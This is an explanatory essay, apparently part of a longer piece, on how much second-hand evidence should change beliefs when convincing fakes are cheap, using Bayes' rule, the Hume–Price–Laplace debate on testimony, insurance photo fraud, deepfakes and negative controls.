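# How to judge evidence when forgery costs nothing, and what this means for people overseeing AI systems

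## How does a report change what we should believe?

Evidence is information that bears on whether a claim is true. Most of the evidence people use is second-hand, such as testimony, photographs, signed documents, laboratory results and computer logs. People have trusted such evidence partly because convincing fakes were hard to make, since forging a contract took skill and doctoring a film took a studio. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, has removed much of that difficulty. Judges, insurers, ordinary viewers and the people who supervise AI systems now have to decide how much a piece of evidence should change their beliefs if somebody could have faked it in a minute.

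Philosophers have long asked how far to trust a report, most famously David Hume in his eighteenth-century argument about miracles. Later writers restated the question using probability, which requires a few terms and one rule of arithmetic.

### Claims and reports

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "a collision dented this bumper" or "the program passed its tests". A report is anything that someone receives as evidence that a claim is true. Spoken testimony is the simplest kind. Photographs seem different because they look more like physical traces, such as footprints, than like somebody's word. Lawyers have never quite settled whether to treat them as traces or as testimony.

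*Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng, 2026) describes two ways American courts have treated pictures. Under the older theory, a photograph was "pictorial testimony": it illustrated what a witness said and was no more credible than the witness who vouched for it. This theory fit surveillance footage poorly, because often nobody had watched the scene being recorded. Courts therefore developed a "silent witness" theory, under which a picture is admissible if the process that created it was reliable enough. Under both theories, the viewer depends on a person or a process that stands between the event and the image.

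The same holds for much of what machines produce. Roth (2017), in *Machine Testimony*, a study of machine evidence in American law, asks whether a conclusion drawn from an item requires trust in its source. A breath-alcohol reading requires that trust, but a printout used only to show that the printer had toner does not, since anyone can look at the ink. In Roth's opening case, officers arrested a man near the US-Mexico border who said he had been on the Mexican side. An officer entered satellite coordinates into Google Earth, and the program placed a digital tack on the US side. The appeal court agreed that the tack was a "clear assertion" and would have been hearsay if a person had placed it by hand, but admitted it as the product of a mechanical process. Roth argues that the machine's credibility still needed to be examined, even though the process was mechanical.

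Roth also separates tampering from error. If someone alters a machine's output afterwards, the output is not authentic. If the machine got things wrong because of its design, inputs or wear, the output is authentic but not credible. A log, meaning a record of a system's actions and their results, can have either fault. Someone can edit the file, and a faulty program can write "backup complete" when no backup exists. Either way, a person who has only the log has a convincing record of something that never happened. So it makes sense to treat photographs, documents and logs as reports, and to judge each as one would judge a witness's account.

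### Bayes' rule

The prior is how probable someone considers a claim before seeing a piece of evidence. The posterior is how probable they consider it after taking that evidence into account. Bayes' rule, named after the British cleric Thomas Bayes, connects the two.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 90% has odds of 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by themselves plus one: 9 / 10 is 90% again. In this form the rule reads:

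posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises belief in the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves belief unchanged, however striking the evidence looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains that in medical testing, the ratio is the test's true positive rate divided by its false positive rate.

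The odds form is useful partly because it separates a person's prior opinion from the contribution of the evidence. Two people who disagree about a claim can still agree on how often such evidence turns up when claims of that kind are true and when they are false. If they do, any remaining disagreement comes from their priors, which they can argue about directly.

### An insurer and a photograph

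Suppose an insurer asks everyone who claims for car damage to send a photograph. The law firm Debevoise's briefing *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) notes that insurers pay claims based on submitted images of damage, much as banks accept images of cheques and employers accept pictures of receipts.

The insurer believes that 90% of claims are genuine. Of the genuine claimants, 95% send a convincing photograph, meaning one that passes the insurer's checks, and the other 5% lose the picture or send a blurred one. Only 5% of false claimants send a convincing photograph, because faking one is hard. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.05, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds of 9 by 19 gives posterior odds of 171, so a convincing photograph raises the insurer's belief that the claim is genuine from 90% to 171 / 172, about 99.4%.

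Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 10,000 claims, the insurer should expect the following.

| | Genuine claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing photograph | 8,550 | 50 |
| No convincing photograph | 450 | 950 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 |

Of the 8,600 claims that come with a convincing photograph, 8,550 (99.4%) are genuine. Of the 1,400 that come without one, only 450 are genuine, so the insurer's belief that such a claim is genuine should fall from 90% to about 32%. The presence or absence of a convincing photograph is informative only because false claimants have trouble producing one.

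The figures in this example are invented, but the prior is not outlandish. *Background on Insurance Fraud* (2019) cites industry estimates that fraud makes up about 10% of what property and casualty insurers lose and spend on handling losses each year. That is a share of money, and the share of claims could be quite different. Some of these estimates also rest on very little evidence. Rutgers' *Misinformation About Insurance Fraud* (2024) calls one updated total for American insurance fraud "indefensible" because the task force behind it chose to do no independent research on the amount. An insurer may therefore have to use a rough guess as its prior.

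The answer depends heavily on the prior. If the insurer had reason to think a particular claimant was only 10% likely to be honest, the same photograph, with the same ratio of 19, would raise that figure to about 68%.

### The false-report rate

The 5% in the example is the false-report rate, which is the probability that convincing evidence for a claim appears when the claim is false. It differs from the share of convincing photographs that are false, which is 50 in 8,600, or about 0.6%. People often confuse these two kinds of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with American death statistics for 2000. About 57% of the people who died that year were 75 or older, while only about 8% of people aged 75 or older died.

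The strength of the photograph as evidence depends as much on the false-report rate as on the 95%. The ratio would fall from 19 to 9.5 if genuine claimants sent convincing photographs half as often, or if false claimants sent them twice as often. But lowering the false-report rate can raise the ratio much further than increasing the 95% can. The 95% can rise only to 100%, which would lift the ratio from 19 to 20. If the false-report rate fell from 5% to 1%, the ratio would be 95, and at 0.1% it would be 950.

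Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, summarize this as "evidence lives in the denominator", meaning the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Their example comes from neuroscience, where researchers use AI to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at from that person's brain activity. Suppose a judge asks only whether the reconstruction looks realistic. One that really draws on the brain data might pass 95% of the time, but a spurious one might pass 90% of the time, because the image generator makes everything look realistic. The ratio is then about 1.06, so passing is very weak evidence. If the judge must instead use the reconstruction to pick the true picture out of 100 candidates, a good reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one about 1% of the time, for a ratio of 90. These figures are illustrative, but they show how the same image can be almost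 worthless or very strong evidence depending on the test it has to pass.

The denominator is easy to overlook. A claims handler who looks at a photograph and thinks "that is just what hail does to a bonnet" has considered only what a genuine claim would produce. The handler also has to consider how often a photograph like this one would arrive if there had been no hail.

Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, applies the same reasoning to deepfakes, realistic videos made with machine learning that tend to show people doing or saying things they never did. He compares them to snakes, an analogy that Harris (2022) sets out in *Real Fakes*. The coral snake is venomous and brightly patterned, and some harmless king snakes have nearly the same pattern. The pattern is a good sign of venom where no king snakes live but a weaker one where they do, even though the coral snakes look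 the same in both places. On this account, a genuine recording likewise carries less information once convincing deepfakes circulate alongside it.

### Cheap, common and convincing fakes

Discussions of forgery often conflate how easy a fake is to make, how often people make one, and how often it passes inspection. Each can change without the others, so we have to separate them to tell how the false-report rate has changed.

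Forgery has clearly become easier in the insurer's line of business. *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science* (2025) warns that someone with no professional editing skills could now alter a picture of an undamaged car to show realistic damage, and choose where the damage appears and how severe it is. This tells the insurer what a dishonest claimant could do, but not how many will do it.

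The number of fakes depends on motives, penalties and policing as well as on how easy fakes are to make. Cheng points out that people accept banknotes without much thought because counterfeits are rare, partly because of security features and partly because governments hunt down and punish counterfeiters. Spoken lies have always been easy to produce, so a sensible listener considers the speaker's incentives and what else supports the story. Harris imagines a society of saints whose videos would remain good evidence because, although they could fake anything, they would have no temptation to do it. He argues that the threat to knowledge comes from the propensity for convincing and relevant fakes to appear, which depends on motive as well as ability. A clip of a politician uttering a slur is as easy to fake as one of the same politician uttering a platitude, but it deserves more suspicion because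 far more people would have a reason to fake it.

Even a common kind of fake does little harm if inspectors catch it, but the evidence suggests that people struggle to do so by eye. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to tell photographs from AI-generated pictures. On average they were right 54% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. Pavão chose difficult cases, and the viewers took only about seven seconds over each, so a trained claims handler with the original file might well do better. The figure also combines two kinds of error, mistaking fakes for real pictures and mistaking real pictures for fakes, and only the first adds to the false-report rate.

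Counts of detected fraud are a poor guide to any of this. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) reports that the insurer Aviva detected more than 18,400 suspect claims in 2025, a record for the company. More attempts or better inspection could explain the increase. The count also excludes fakes that went undetected.

Leaving honest mistakes aside, the insurer's false-report rate is the share of false claimants who send a fake multiplied by the share of those fakes that pass inspection. If one false claimant in ten sends a fake and half of the fakes pass, the rate is 5%. It is also 5% if half of the false claimants send fakes and one fake in ten passes. Today's photographs are equally good evidence in both cases. But if every false claimant began sending fakes and inspection stayed the same, the rate would rise to 50% for the insurer that had relied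 on claimants' reluctance to send fakes, and to only 10% for the insurer that had relied on its inspectors.

How easy it is to fake a photograph affects both parts of that multiplication, though it isn't one of them. When a fake takes a minute and no skill, more people may try, and those who fail can try again with a better picture. The insurer's figure of 5% was based on faking being hard. Once faking is easy, the same photograph of the same dented bumper can arrive with nothing visibly wrong with it, while the rate has risen above 5% to a level the insurer hasn't measured.

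## Should we doubt a report because the event is improbable?

The insurer expected most claims to be genuine, so a convincing photograph only had to confirm what was already likely. Many reports, however, concern events that hardly ever happen. People rightly believe a single newspaper's report that a particular ticket out of a million won the lottery, even though Bayes' rule seems to require a much stronger report for such an improbable event. Eighteenth-century writers encountered this puzzle while arguing about miracles. Whether an event's improbability should make us doubt a report of it depends on what else a mistaken or lying witness could have said.

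### Hume's maxim

David Hume's essay "Of Miracles" appeared in 1748 as a section of the book now called *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*. Peter Millican's *Weighing Up Hume on Miracles* (2025) presents it as a reply to John Locke. Locke held that experience should normally govern what we believe, but he made an exception for events that would serve God's purposes. He thought the strangeness of such an event need not count against a good report of it.

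Hume argued that we trust testimony only because experience has shown that certain kinds of witness usually tell the truth. Factors such as the number of witnesses, their character and their manner of speaking therefore count in a report's favour, while the unusualness of the event counts against it. A miracle is the extreme case, because Hume defined it as a violation of a law of nature, and unbroken experience supports each such law. If excellent witnesses report that a dead man came back to life, there is strong evidence on both sides, and Hume thought we should accept whichever is stronger.

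In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding*, Hume concluded that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it reports. By "more miraculous" he meant less probable. If he heard of a resurrection, he would weigh the possibility that it happened against the possibility that the report was false, and "always reject the greater miracle". In nearly every case, it is more probable that somebody lied or made a mistake.

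This maxim works well for some reports unrelated to religion. In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Millican imagines a man, Fred, who takes a test for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test gives the right answer 99.9% of the time, whether or not the person has the condition, and Fred tests positive. A wrong result has a probability of one in a thousand, far higher than the condition's one in a million, so by Hume's maxim Fred should not believe the test.

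Counting cases confirms this. Out of a billion people, 1,000 have the condition, and 999 of them test positive. Another 999,999 people test positive without having it. Fred's chance of having the condition is therefore about 1 in 1,002. Most people would guess that his chance is very high, because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how rare the condition is. Psychologists call this the base rate fallacy, and Millican credits Hume with anticipating the discovery by more than two centuries.

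### Price's reply

In *Four Dissertations* (1767), Richard Price, the minister who had Thomas Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes's death, objected to Hume that we constantly accept reports of events that were extremely improbable beforehand. Earman (1993), in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles*, illustrates the point with a newspaper report that ticket 11,423 has won a lottery. As the number of tickets grows, the event becomes less probable, but readers are no less inclined to believe the report.

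Hume's maxim gives an absurd result when applied to lottery reports. Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and the newspaper prints the wrong winner 1% of the time. An error is then ten thousand times more probable than a win for any particular ticket, so a reader who followed the maxim would reject every lottery result the paper printed, even though 99% of them are correct.

Ordinary conversation raises the same difficulty. Millican imagines meeting a man in Oxford who gives his name as Amyas Merivale. People give false names more often than one time in 150,000, which is roughly Oxford's population, and a randomly chosen person there is much less likely to have that name than to give a false one. It would still be odd to doubt him.

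Price concluded from such cases that a report from a witness with no motive to deceive is as probable as the witness is reliable, however improbable the event was beforehand. If the witness is wrong one time in ten, for example, the report has a probability of nine in ten. This works for the lottery, but Fred's positive result is almost certainly wrong even though his test is right 999 times in 1,000. Hume's rule handles Fred's case correctly but fails for the lottery.

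### Laplace's two urns

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the arithmetic that explains both cases. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), he imagined a witness who watches someone draw from an urn and tells the truth nine times in ten. For simplicity, the witness always sees the draw correctly, so any false report is a lie.

In one version the urn holds 1,000 tickets, numbered from 1 to 1,000, and the witness announces number 79. This can happen in two ways. Either 79 came out and he told the truth, or another number came out, he lied, and he happened to pick 79 from the 999 numbers that he could falsely have named. If he has no preference among those numbers, the probabilities are:

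true report of 79 = 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000

false report of 79 = 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999 = 1/10,000

A true report is nine times as probable as a false one, so the announcement is 90% likely to be true. This matches the witness's general rate of honesty, as Price would have expected.

In the other version the urn holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness announces "white". The prior is again one in a thousand, but the result is very different:

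true report of white = 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000

false report of white = 999/1,000 × 1/10 = 999/10,000

The credibility of the report is now 9 / (9 + 999), or about 0.9%, even though the witness is the same and a white ball was exactly as improbable as number 79. The 1/999 factor is gone because a liar who has seen a black ball can only report "white".

The same results follow from the odds form of Bayes' rule. The prior odds are 1 to 999 in both urns. For "white", the false-report rate is one in ten, which gives a likelihood ratio of 9 and posterior odds of 9 to 999. For number 79, the false-report rate is one in ten multiplied by one in 999, or about one in 10,000, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8,991 and posterior odds of 9 to 1.

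The contrast grows with the size of the urns. With a million tickets, a report of number 79 still has a 90% chance of being true, because drawing 79 and falsely reporting 79 become rarer together. With a million balls, of which one is white, a report of "white" has only about one chance in 111,000 of being true. Price was right that the size of a lottery makes no difference, but this doesn't hold for every improbable event.

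Millican points out that the witness's beliefs about the balls matter, not the balls themselves. If the witness wrongly believed that every ball in the urn had a different colour, he would have many colours to choose from when he lied. False reports of "white" would then become rarer as the number of balls increased, and the case would be more like the lottery.

This explains why detail can make a report more credible even as it makes the event less probable. Millican's example is a radio announcement that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the 1967 Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence stopped all the leading horses. Even if one such announcement in twenty contained a mistake, hardly any of those mistakes would involve naming that horse and inventing that pile-up. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Fred's test, because it can be wrong about a healthy person in only one way,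 by giving a positive result.

Real errors are seldom spread evenly over all the alternatives. Laplace's *On the Probability of Testimonies* warns that a witness may more easily confuse numbers that look alike, and Earman suggests that a newspaper is most likely to swap two digits or copy one of them wrongly. Such slips need not weaken the argument much. If every error consisted of swapping the last two digits, a false report of 79 would require 97 to have been drawn, which happens only once in a thousand drawings. The rate of false reports of 79 would still be about one in 10,000. The argument weakens when errors about many different numbers lead to the same false report.

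### A witness with a stake

A motive can make a witness favor one particular lie. Laplace supposed that the witness had bet heavily on number 79 and would gain credit if people believed it had been drawn. He still tells the truth nine times in ten, but when he lies, he now tends to say 79.

If one lie in nine names 79, the probability of a false report of 79 rises from 1/10,000 to 111/10,000, and the credibility of the announcement falls from 90% to 9/120, or 7.5%. Laplace noticed that the same stake could also make the witness more truthful when 79 really comes out. Even if the witness never lied then, the credibility would rise only to 10/121, about 8.3%.

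If the witness always names 79 when lying, the calculation is the same as for the white ball. Over 10,000 drawings, we should expect the following reports.

| Announcement | True reports | False reports | Share true |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| "79", lies spread evenly | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| "79", named in one lie out of nine | 9 | 111 | 7.5% |
| "79", named in every lie | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |
| "White" | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

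The witness tells the truth nine times in ten in each of the first three rows, so an investigator who measured only how often he did so could not tell the rows apart. The investigator might catch him by recording the numbers he announces, since a witness who names 79 in every lie announces it about a hundred times too often, but someone who hears only one announcement can't make this check.

The bias can be weak. If only one lie in a hundred named 79, about ten times the share expected by chance, the announcement would be slightly more likely to be false than true.

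We can therefore believe reports of very improbable events when a false report could easily have said something else. Targeted forgery removes this protection because the forger starts with the claim he wants people to believe and makes evidence to fit it, rather than picking a false claim at random.

In the insurer's case, a claimant who uploads the wrong file by accident will almost never send a picture of hail damage on the right model of car, in the right colour, with the right number plate. Those details are therefore good evidence against an accidental mix-up, but much weaker evidence against fraud, because a dishonest claimant would try to include them all.

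Laplace used the same reasoning against an argument he attributed to Pascal and to a mathematician named Craig. Witnesses say God has promised an infinite number of happy lives to anyone who obeys a certain rule. According to the argument, a small chance of an infinite reward is worth taking, however doubtful the witnesses are. Laplace replied that people inventing a promise would have every reason to invent the largest one, much as a lying witness to a draw from an urn might announce the highest number.

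Suppose that such a witness lies one time in ten and picks the highest number in half of his lies. By Laplace's formula, the credibility of his announcement is less than 1 / (1 + n/20), where n is the number of tickets. Multiplying the n promised lives by that probability gives less than 20, however large n becomes, because the credibility shrinks almost as fast as the promise grows.

Price partly foresaw the problem of motive. His principle applied only to witnesses with no reason to deceive, and, as Earman reports, he accepted that improbable events can weaken testimony by tempting people to lie. The witness with a stake is therefore not a counterexample to Price's principle, but the white ball case is, because that witness has no stake and his report is still almost worthless.

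### Earman's criticism of Hume

Philosophers still disagree about how much of Hume's argument survives this arithmetic. Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), considers the original parts almost wholly without merit. He isn't defending religion, since he finds nothing attractive in Christian doctrine. He objects that Hume claimed to have a general argument against miracle reports, when the evidence has to be examined case by case.

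Earman restates the maxim using posteriors, the probabilities after the witness has testified. The probability that the miracle happened and the probability that the report is false then add up to 100%, so calling the falsehood "more miraculous" means that the miracle is more probable than the falsehood. On this reading, the maxim is that we should believe a miracle probably happened only if the testimony makes it more likely than not. Earman calls this an "unhelpful tautology".

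Hume may have meant something stronger, namely that unbroken experience against an event reduces its probability to zero. Bayes' rule would then make any testimony useless, because zero multiplied by any ratio is zero. Earman objects that scientists don't reason this way. They spend time and money looking for proton decay, which no one has ever observed, and the search would be pointless if its probability were zero. If the prior probability is tiny but not zero, strong enough testimony can overcome it, for example testimony from many independent witnesses.

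Hume softened his conclusion. In earlier editions of the *Enquiry*, he wrote that no testimony for a miracle could "ever possibly amount to a Probability". In the 1768 edition, published the year after Price's book, he wrote only that none ever had. Earman leaves open whether Price prompted the change.

In his reply to Earman, Millican defends Hume against the charge of triviality by pointing out that Hume asked whether testimony "of such a kind" would be false. Hume was comparing how often that kind of testimony is false with how rare that kind of event is, and a person could estimate both before hearing the particular report. The comparison is not a tautology, since it gave Fred the right answer when most people would have got it wrong.

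Millican shows what Hume needed to assume for this to work. Let m be the probability of the event, and let f be the probability that this kind of testimony is false, whatever it happens to report. Then:

true report of the event = m × (1 − f)

false report of the event = (1 − m) × f

The first is larger than the second exactly when m is larger than f, which is Hume's maxim. The algebra is sound, but it depends on f being the same for every report of that kind. Millican calls this the Independence Assumption. Price relied on it too when he supposed that a witness who is wrong one time in ten lends the same credibility to every event he reports.

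### Why testimony has no fixed force

In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, Millican uses an imaginary daily draw to reject the assumption. The draw has four possible outcomes, each 100 times less likely than the one before. A newspaper reports the right outcome 97% of the time and each of the three wrong outcomes 1% of the time. Millican calculates how often each report would be true.

| Reported outcome | Prior | Share of reports that are true |
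|---|---:|---:|
| A | 99% | 99.99% |
| B | 0.99% | 49.24% |
| C | 0.0099% | 0.95% |
| D | 0.000099% | less than 0.01% |

The figure for B shows how this happens. In about 101 million draws, B occurs a million times, and the paper correctly reports it 970,000 times. A occurs 100 million times, and the paper falsely reports B in 1% of those draws, or a million times. True and false reports of B are therefore almost equally common.

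Price's principle can't explain this table. The newspaper is 97% accurate about every outcome, yet its reports range from nearly certain to nearly worthless. Hume was right that reports of improbable outcomes are less credible, but his maxim gets the numbers wrong. It compares B's prior of about 1% with the newspaper's error rate of 3%, which implies that a report of B is probably false. The report is actually about as likely to be true as false, because only one error in three produces the word "B". In the numbered urn, Hume's comparison is wrong by a factor of 999.

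Millican traces the mistake to the same confusion that the American death statistics illustrated. The newspaper's 97% is the probability of a true report given the draw, but a reader needs the probability of the draw given the report. The first probability is the same for all four outcomes but the second is not, and Hume's maxim requires the second to be fixed.

In real cases, a witness's error rate may depend on what is actually there. Millican observes that someone looking across a foggy Scottish loch at twilight might mistake a floating log for a sea monster. There is no reason to expect that person to mistake a sea monster for a log equally often.

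Palonen (2016), in *A Bayesian baseline for belief in uncommon events*, models a case where we have many reports of a common event and one report of an uncommon event. The model assumes that witnesses are as likely to mistake the common event for the uncommon one as the reverse. As reports of the common event accumulate, the uncommon event looks rarer, but the witnesses also look more reliable, since careless ones would have reported the uncommon event by mistake before now. These two effects balance, so the uncommon event has about a 50% chance of having happened. Even if we knew that three earlier reports of uncommon events were false, the next would still have about a 20% chance of being true.

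Palonen admits that this depends on witnesses being no more likely to err about the uncommon event than about the common one. That condition fails when a witness has a stake in the answer, because he could report a thousand black balls faithfully and then falsely announce "white" when he stood to gain from it. A good record on matters where nobody had a reason to lie is therefore weak evidence about reports that somebody might want to fake.

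### What survives of the maxim

Millican proposes revising Hume's maxim to say that testimony can make an improbable event more likely than not only if the event is more probable than a false report of that particular event would be on an occasion when it didn't happen.

To prove this, let T be the probability that the report appears if the event happens, and F the false-report rate. Given the report, the event is more likely than not when m × T is greater than (1 − m) × F. Millican assumes that T is smaller than 1 − m, which means that the event's chance of going unreported if it happens is greater than m. Then (1 − m) × F is greater than T × F, so m × T is also greater than T × F. Dividing by T shows that m is greater than F.

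Laplace's examples fit this rule. Number 79 has a prior of one in 1,000. If the witness's lies are spread evenly over the wrong numbers, the false-report rate for 79 is about one in 10,000. That is below the prior, so the report passes. The false-report rate is one in ten for the white ball and for the witness who names 79 in every lie. That is 100 times the prior, so both reports fail.

A false-report rate below the event's prior probability is necessary for a report to be credible, but it isn't always enough. Suppose an event has a prior of one in 1,000 and the false-report rate is slightly lower, at nine in 10,000, but witnesses report the event only half the time when it happens. False reports would then outnumber true ones by nearly two to one.

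Anyone who uses the revised maxim has to find out how a report like this one could have arisen if the event had not happened. The maxim therefore does not justify dismissing improbable reports wholesale, which Hume had hoped to do. Millican thinks the need to explain how reports arise makes the argument depend mainly on the second part of Hume's essay, which concerns human psychology. Hume observed there that people enjoy astonishing stories and like to pass them on, and that a believer may knowingly repeat a false story to promote a holy cause.

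Each of these remarks gives a reason to expect false reports to cluster around miracles instead of spreading over everything else a witness could have invented, much as the stake drew the witness's lies towards number 79. The remarks therefore affect the figure that decides the case, though they may well be platitudes that Hume's opponents already accepted, as Earman says in dismissing them.

People can also accept the revised maxim and still disagree about the prior. Millican argues that Hume was wrong to treat a miracle as just a very improbable event. A Christian can agree that the dead stay dead in the ordinary course of nature, while believing that God intervened to resurrect Jesus. More examples of people staying dead will not settle the disagreement between that Christian and a sceptic. Millican believes the sceptic does better to point to the lack of good evidence for supernatural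 intervention of any kind.

Experience can also mislead us about less exotic matters. Hume's example was an Indian prince who refused to believe in ice because he had never seen water freeze. The prince could have applied the revised maxim with correct arithmetic and still rejected a true report, because his prior was far too low.

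## What is evidence worth once anyone can fake it?

The insurer estimated its false-report rate at 5% when photographs of dented cars were hard to fake. Insurance Business' *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together* (2026) describes doctored photographs as "a few taps away", so the insurer has to recalculate that rate. When a convincing fake takes almost no money, skill or time to make, a photograph is weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how many dishonest claimants forge photographs and how many forgeries the inspectors catch.

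### The insurer's photographs again

Let r be the share of false claimants who forge a photograph, and s the chance that a forgery passes the insurer's checks. The false-report rate is then r × s. The insurer still believes 90% of claims are genuine, and 95% of genuine claimants still send a convincing photograph.

| False-report rate (r × s) | Likelihood ratio of a convincing photograph | Belief after a convincing photograph | Belief if none arrives |
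|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 19 | 99.4% | 32% |
| 30% | 3.2 | 96.6% | 39% |
| 95% | 1 | 90% | 90% |

The middle row could arise if 60% of false claimants forged photographs and half of their forgeries passed. The ratio would be 0.95 / 0.30, or about 3.2, which raises the odds from 9 to 28.5. In the last row, false claimants send convincing photographs as often as genuine claimants. The ratio is 1, so the insurer's belief stays at the prior.

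A missing photograph also stops being informative. At a false-report rate of 95%, 9,500 out of 10,000 claims come with a convincing photograph, and 8,550 of those are genuine. The other 500 come without one, and 450 of those are genuine. The genuine share is 90% in both groups, so an insurer that still treated a missing photograph as suspicious would mostly trouble honest people who had lost a picture.

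As the false-report rate rises, a convincing photograph loses its value as evidence faster than a missing one does. At a rate of 30%, a convincing photograph has lost most of its value, but a missing one still lowers belief to 39%, because 70% of false claimants fail to produce one.

Weakened evidence can still be useful. Suppose the insurer pays immediately whenever it is at least 95% sure that a claim is genuine. A convincing photograph would be enough until the false-report rate reached 45%, nine times its old level.

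For r × s to reach 95%, r and s must each be at least 95%, so nearly every false claimant would have to forge a photograph and nearly every forgery would have to pass. Free forgery guarantees neither, and r depends on motives as well as technology. If r and s were both 100%, a convincing photograph would slightly lower belief in the claim, to 89.5%, because honest claimants sometimes lose their pictures, while every false claimant would have one.

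### How often a forgery passes

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) gives a measure of s for untrained viewers, who judged real and synthetic pictures of the kinds people submit as legal evidence. For damaged electronics, they accepted 43.1% of the fakes and rejected 31.2% of the real ones. If every false claimant forged and the insurer relied on viewers like these, the ratio would be 68.8 / 43.1, or about 1.6. A photograph that passed would raise belief only from 90% to about 93.5%.

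The viewers were more suspicious of receipts. They accepted only 29.1% of the fakes but rejected 51.3% of the real ones, so they were still only about 1.7 times as likely to accept a real receipt as a fake one. They rejected more fakes, but also so many real receipts that their acceptance was hardly better evidence that a receipt was real.

A forger can also raise s without making better forgeries, by adding more true statements around the false ones. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) models a checker who verifies only five statements, picked at random, from a document. Half of the documents are wholly accurate, and the other half contain two false statements each. If every document has ten statements, an inaccurate document passes about 22% of the time, and a pass raises the checker's belief that a document is accurate from 50% to 82%. With 80 statements per document,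 an inaccurate document passes about 88% of the time, and a pass raises that belief only to 53%.

Padding a document with true statements therefore makes it more likely to pass and the pass less informative. To keep belief at 80% or more, the checker would have to verify five statements out of ten, or 40 out of 80. In the model, the checker chooses statements at random and never misjudges one. A claims handler who checked the prices and dates first might catch more, but a text generator can supply the padding with no effort.

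### Why polishing an exhibit adds no evidence

Kamitani and Shirakawa write that "evidence lives in the denominator", which implies that making an exhibit look better does not make it stronger evidence. For example, a dark patch might appear in 80% of blurred photographs of a bumper when the bumper has a dent and in 20% when it has only a shadow, giving the patch a ratio of 80/20, or 4. If software then redraws every dark patch as a realistic dent, the picture looks far more convincing, but the ratio is still 4 because the software also redraws the patches caused by shadows.

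A crisp dent would be weaker evidence of damage if the program also drew one in half of the photographs that had no dark patch. Crisp dents would then appear in 90% of the pictures of dented bumpers and 60% of the pictures of undamaged ones, and the ratio would fall to 1.5.

Kamitani and Shirakawa base this point on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Information about the bumper enters the evidence when light from it reaches the camera. Each later step works only with what the previous step passed on, so it can keep or lose that information but cannot add to it. Sharpening may still help a person notice something the camera recorded, but new information has to come from another source, such as a mechanic who saw the car. The theorem concerns the average over many cases, so a single polished picture may happen to look right.

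Detail can still make a generated picture seem like stronger evidence than it is. Developers train generators to produce convincing pictures, so the range of likely outputs is far narrower than a viewer may assume. The viewer may treat the picture like a number drawn from Laplace's urn, feeling that it could have come out in a million different ways and that only the truth would have produced this one. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the resulting overestimate "phantom evidence".

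In their illustration, 90% of genuine outputs look convincing, and the viewer assumes that only one spurious output in a million does. The viewer therefore believes that a genuine output is 900,000 times as likely to look convincing as a spurious one. If one spurious output in 50 actually looks convincing, the true ratio is 45. If the maker also tries 20 times and shows only the best result, the chance that the spurious output shown looks convincing rises to about a third, and the ratio falls to 2.7.

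### Negative controls

Kamitani and Shirakawa's remedy is to measure how often convincing results appear when nothing real is behind them. In a negative control, a tester runs cases known to be false through the usual checks and counts how many pass. In the brain-imaging example, researchers could shuffle the records so that each scan was paired with a picture its subject had not seen. If equally convincing reconstructions still appeared, looking convincing would be no evidence that a reconstruction was faithful.

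The insurer could ask its staff to photograph undamaged cars, add dents with an image generator and submit claims under invented names. If 30 out of 100 forgeries passed, s would be about 30%. The test has to copy the whole procedure a real forger would use. If real forgers can make 20 pictures and send the best, the staff must do the same, or they will underestimate s.

This test does not measure r, because staff forge on instruction, which doesn't show how many claimants would forge. The insurer could estimate r × s directly by sending engineers to examine a random sample of the cars, then counting how many of the claims found to be false had come with a convincing photograph.

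Negative controls can also mislead. Sometimes nobody can remove the thing under test without visibly changing something else. In the test where a judge uses a reconstruction to pick the true picture from 100 candidates, a spurious reconstruction might succeed if the wrong candidates differed from the right one in something as crude as brightness. The result also applies only to the conditions of the test, so this year's forgeries may pass far more often than the ones tested last year.

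Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge that their mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference and that their main worked example comes from their own earlier research. They also accept that the ratio's numerator matters, because a harder test can exclude genuine cases as well as fakes. If the insurer demanded a long video of the damage, it might cut the false-report rate from 30% to 10%. But if only 30% of genuine claimants could comply, the ratio would fall from 3.2 to 3. They therefore recommend choosing the test with the highest ratio, even if another test lets fewer fakes through.

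They also concede that a flood of false material can lower the prior. The insurer's table keeps the prior at 90%, but free forgery might tempt more people to make false claims. If false claims doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 while genuine ones stayed at 9,000, the prior would fall to about 82%, and a photograph with a ratio of 1 would not change it.

### Information lost from genuine recordings

Philosophers have debated the same loss in terms of information. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis borrows a definition from Brian Skyrms, under which a video carries the information that an event happened if its likelihood ratio is above 1. The higher the ratio, the more information the video carries.

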